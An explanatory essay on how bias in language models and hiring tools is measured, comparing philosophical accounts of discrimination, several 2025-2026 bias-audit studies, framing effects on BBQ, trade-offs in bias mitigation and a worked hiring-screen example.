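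Schulz and colleagues think that even a clearly stated harm is the wrong place to start. They argue that harm is not sufficient for discrimination, since a falling coconut or a deserved punishment can harm somebody without wronging them. They also think harm is not necessary. One of their examples is the Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. Schulz and colleagues consider this work unjust because it grew out of colonial exploitation, even if the pay was good by local standards and the work left no psychological damage.

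The example is less decisive than they suggest. If the workers were owed more as a matter of justice, they were worse off than they should have been, and many people would call that a harm. So the example may show only that researchers define harm too narrowly.

Their better example is facial recognition, which has made more mistakes with women and people of color. The usual remedy is more varied training data, but a state that persecutes a minority could use an accurate system to find members of that minority more easily. Schulz and colleagues therefore propose replacing the concept of harm with that of injustice. They draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who considers a structure unjust if, for example, it distributes resources unjustly or violates democratic equality.

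On this view, a test of facial recognition would have to cover who uses the system, whom they search for and what happens to the people they find. Equal error rates would matter little if the police used the system mainly in one neighbourhood. A tester can collect such facts, but deciding whether they amount to injustice requires a political argument. Schulz and colleagues welcome this because they want society, not engineers, to decide what counts as discrimination. But this approach offers little help to a developer who has to choose between two versions of a model next week.

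### Fair equality of chances

Truong and colleagues offer something more practical, based on a principle called fair equality of chances. They ask a tester to specify the harm or benefit at stake, the morally decisive factors that can justify different treatment, and the morally arbitrary factors that can't. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors have the same chances of each harm or benefit, whatever their arbitrary traits:

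F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

F is the probability distribution of the harm or benefit b, d is the set of decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two groups that differ only in arbitrary factors. Many familiar tests follow from different choices of b and d. In the table, the arbitrary factor is always the person's sex.

| Benefit | Decisive factor | What has to be equal for men and women |
|---|---|---|
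| A correct decision | None | Accuracy |
| An interview | None | Selection rates |
| An interview | Being qualified | Selection rates among the qualified, and among the unqualified |
| A respectful reply | None | The share of replies that are respectful |

Accuracy is an odd measure for the first row because applicants want an interview, and an unqualified applicant benefits from being selected by mistake. A correct decision mainly benefits the employer. Accuracy is a better fit for a patient asking about a medicine, who benefits from a correct answer.

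The principle also explains why equal treatment can be a mistake. All three stereotype metrics count every difference as unfair because they are built on the assumption that there are no decisive factors. But a user who mentions belonging to a minority might want to hear about neighbourhoods with strong support networks, and a chatbot that ignored that detail would be less useful.

Truong and colleagues don't claim to settle which factors are arbitrary. Poorer people can't afford a subscription, so paying for one may be an arbitrary reason for better service even if it seems a good one. Because the principle concerns chances, it can also miss some biases against individuals. If having a man's name helped as many applicants as it hurt, men and women could have equal chances even though who got an interview depended on the name.

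### Ten tests of ten models

The choice of method matters partly because these methods don't all measure the same thing. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten existing tests and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the tests concerned gender and occupations. On BBQ and one other test, nearly all the models gave neutral answers almost every time. Guey and colleagues report that the other eight tests detected bias.

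This is doubtful for some of the eight. Guey and colleagues averaged the size of the models' scores and ignored their direction, so random variation alone would produce an average above zero. On Discrim-Eval, a set of yes-or-no decisions, the average size was 0.04, but the average score was 0.00 with no stable direction. The evidence is better for five tests in which the direction stayed the same in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions.

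The tests' rankings of the models by bias agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07, and random rankings would have averaged 0.12. Mistral Large had the most stereotyped scores on WinoBias (0.83) and Marked Personas (0.75), but scored 0.00 on a hiring test that made it choose between two equal candidates. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score on Marked Personas (0.16) and one of the lowest on WinoBias (0.11), but scored −0.62 on the hiring test, a strong preference for women.

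This could happen because the models are too similar to rank, or because the tests measure different things. To find out which, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Several tests then gave more consistent results between the two halves of their questions, but those results still didn't agree across tests. The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six tests that could be compared.

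The direction of the bias also depended on the type of test. Models followed gender stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, but mostly favored women when they had to choose a person. In a version of the choice test about social class, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. A company that used only one of these tests might adjust its model in the wrong direction for its purposes.

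With 12 to 40 questions per test and nine models in the ranking, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 38 questions on the hiring test, which had 12, and about 1,000 on another test, which had 32. They also had to leave Claude Sonnet 4 out of the ranking because it refused to choose between candidates based on their names. Refusing is arguably the best answer, so they suggest reporting refusals separately.

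New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. On this evidence, an audit can be a reasonable way to look for a particular bias, but a company shouldn't use a single score to pick the least biased model.

### The wording of the question

Even a single test can give different results when the wording changes. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, compare bias scores for positive questions, such as who is good at maths, with scores for negative ones, such as who is bad at it:

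framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

In tests of eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias on BBQ was on average about twice as large with negative wording as with positive wording. On BBQ's disability questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, on a scale where 100 is the strongest possible stereotyping.

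This doesn't necessarily mean that the model's stereotypes changed. BBQ counts naming the disabled person as a stereotyped answer when the question is negative and as an anti-stereotyped answer when it is positive, so a model that tends to name the disabled person regardless of the question will get scores with opposite signs. Averaging the scores for the two kinds of question cancels out this tendency, which a tester who used only negative questions could mistake for prejudice.

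The habit can still affect people. In a test of yes-or-no decisions, Gemma 3 12B favored non-binary people over men when "yes" was the good outcome, and men over non-binary people when "no" was. It may simply have said "yes" more often about non-binary people. If so, non-binary applicants would fare better with an employer who asked the model whether to interview them than with one who asked whether to reject them.

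Testers can't solve the problem by always using negative wording, because the effect of wording varies. In a test of harmful requests about stereotypes, all eight models gave more harmful answers when the wording was positive, perhaps because the stereotype was harder to recognise.

### Repairs that cause other biases

Developers often use a bias score to check whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked. Lim and colleagues found that several prompts meant to reduce bias lowered the average score but left a large framing disparity, which is the difference in score between positively and negatively worded questions. In their own method, the model rewords the question in the opposite way, writes itself a guideline for fair answers and then revises its first answer. This reduced the framing disparity on BBQ by 92% on average, but it takes four calls to the model per question.

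Repairing one bias can also make another worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four repair methods to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt targeted one bias, about race, religion, gender or profession, and they then measured all four. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of attempts. Scores for the other three became significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements.

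These percentages are not quite about bias, because the score also includes a kind of performance. The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three ways to continue: a stereotype, its opposite, and something irrelevant about dogs. The score is

score = coherence × (the smaller of S and 100 − S) ÷ 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a repair brought S to the ideal 50 but reduced coherence to 70, the score would fall to 70, and the repair would seem to have made the model worse.

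Chand and colleagues also report S separately, and there, too, many attempts that reduced the targeted bias increased another. The models are small and the test has only 78 questions about religion, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots. But Bommasani and Liang, using a different measure and older methods, also found that attempts to remove bias generally failed and sometimes increased it. A developer who reduces one bias should therefore also test for others and check ordinary performance.

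### Reading three numbers together

Suppose a company uses a model to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women for interviews. The model is 85% accurate for both groups, but swapping men's and women's names changes 12% of its decisions. It selects 30% of the men and 22% of the women.

The model makes 150 mistakes in each group but, like the bank's loan model, it may make different kinds in each. The table shows two situations that would both produce these accuracies and selection rates.

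| Situation | Group | Qualified | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many qualified | Men | 260 | 55 (21%) | 95 |
| | Women | 260 | 95 (37%) | 55 |
| More qualified men | Men | 300 | 75 (25%) | 75 |
| | Women | 140 | 35 (25%) | 115 |

If equal numbers of men and women are qualified, the model rejects qualified women much more often than qualified men. If 300 men and 140 women are qualified, it rejects a quarter of the qualified applicants in both groups and accepts unqualified women slightly more often than unqualified men. We can't tell from the selection rates which is the case. The gap between the rates is too large to be chance with this many applicants, though it could have been chance with 100 in each group. The women's rate is also 73% of the men's, and under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80% is a sign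 of possible discrimination.

The flip rate doesn't show whether names cause this gap. If the changes are evenly spread across applicants, 120 women's decisions change when they get men's names. If 60 of these women gain an interview and 60 lose one, names make no difference to the women's selection rate. If 100 gain one and 20 lose one, the rate rises from 22% to 30%, and names explain the whole gap. If 10% of decisions changed when the company ran the model again with the same names, names would add little to the flip rate.

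A defender of accuracy would conclude that the model is equally reliable for both groups and that nobody has shown the gap in selection to be unfair. But even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to find out why the decisions flip. As with judges that change their verdicts when two answers swap places, one decision in each flipped pair must be wrong, so a flip rate of 12% means an error rate of at least 6%, averaged over both versions of the résumés.

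A critic would say that an applicant who lost an interview because of a name has grounds for complaint, however accurate the model is overall, and would ask whether the 85% partly measures agreement with prejudiced past decisions. But the critic can't conclude from these three numbers that the model disadvantages women, because it may not in the second situation.

The company and the critic should both want to know how often the model's decisions change when it is rerun on the same input, which names it favors, how many qualified people it rejects in each group, and who decided that those people were qualified. They might still disagree. If hiding the names made decisions independent of them but lowered accuracy to 84%, a company that cared only about accuracy would keep showing the model the names, and the critic would hide them.
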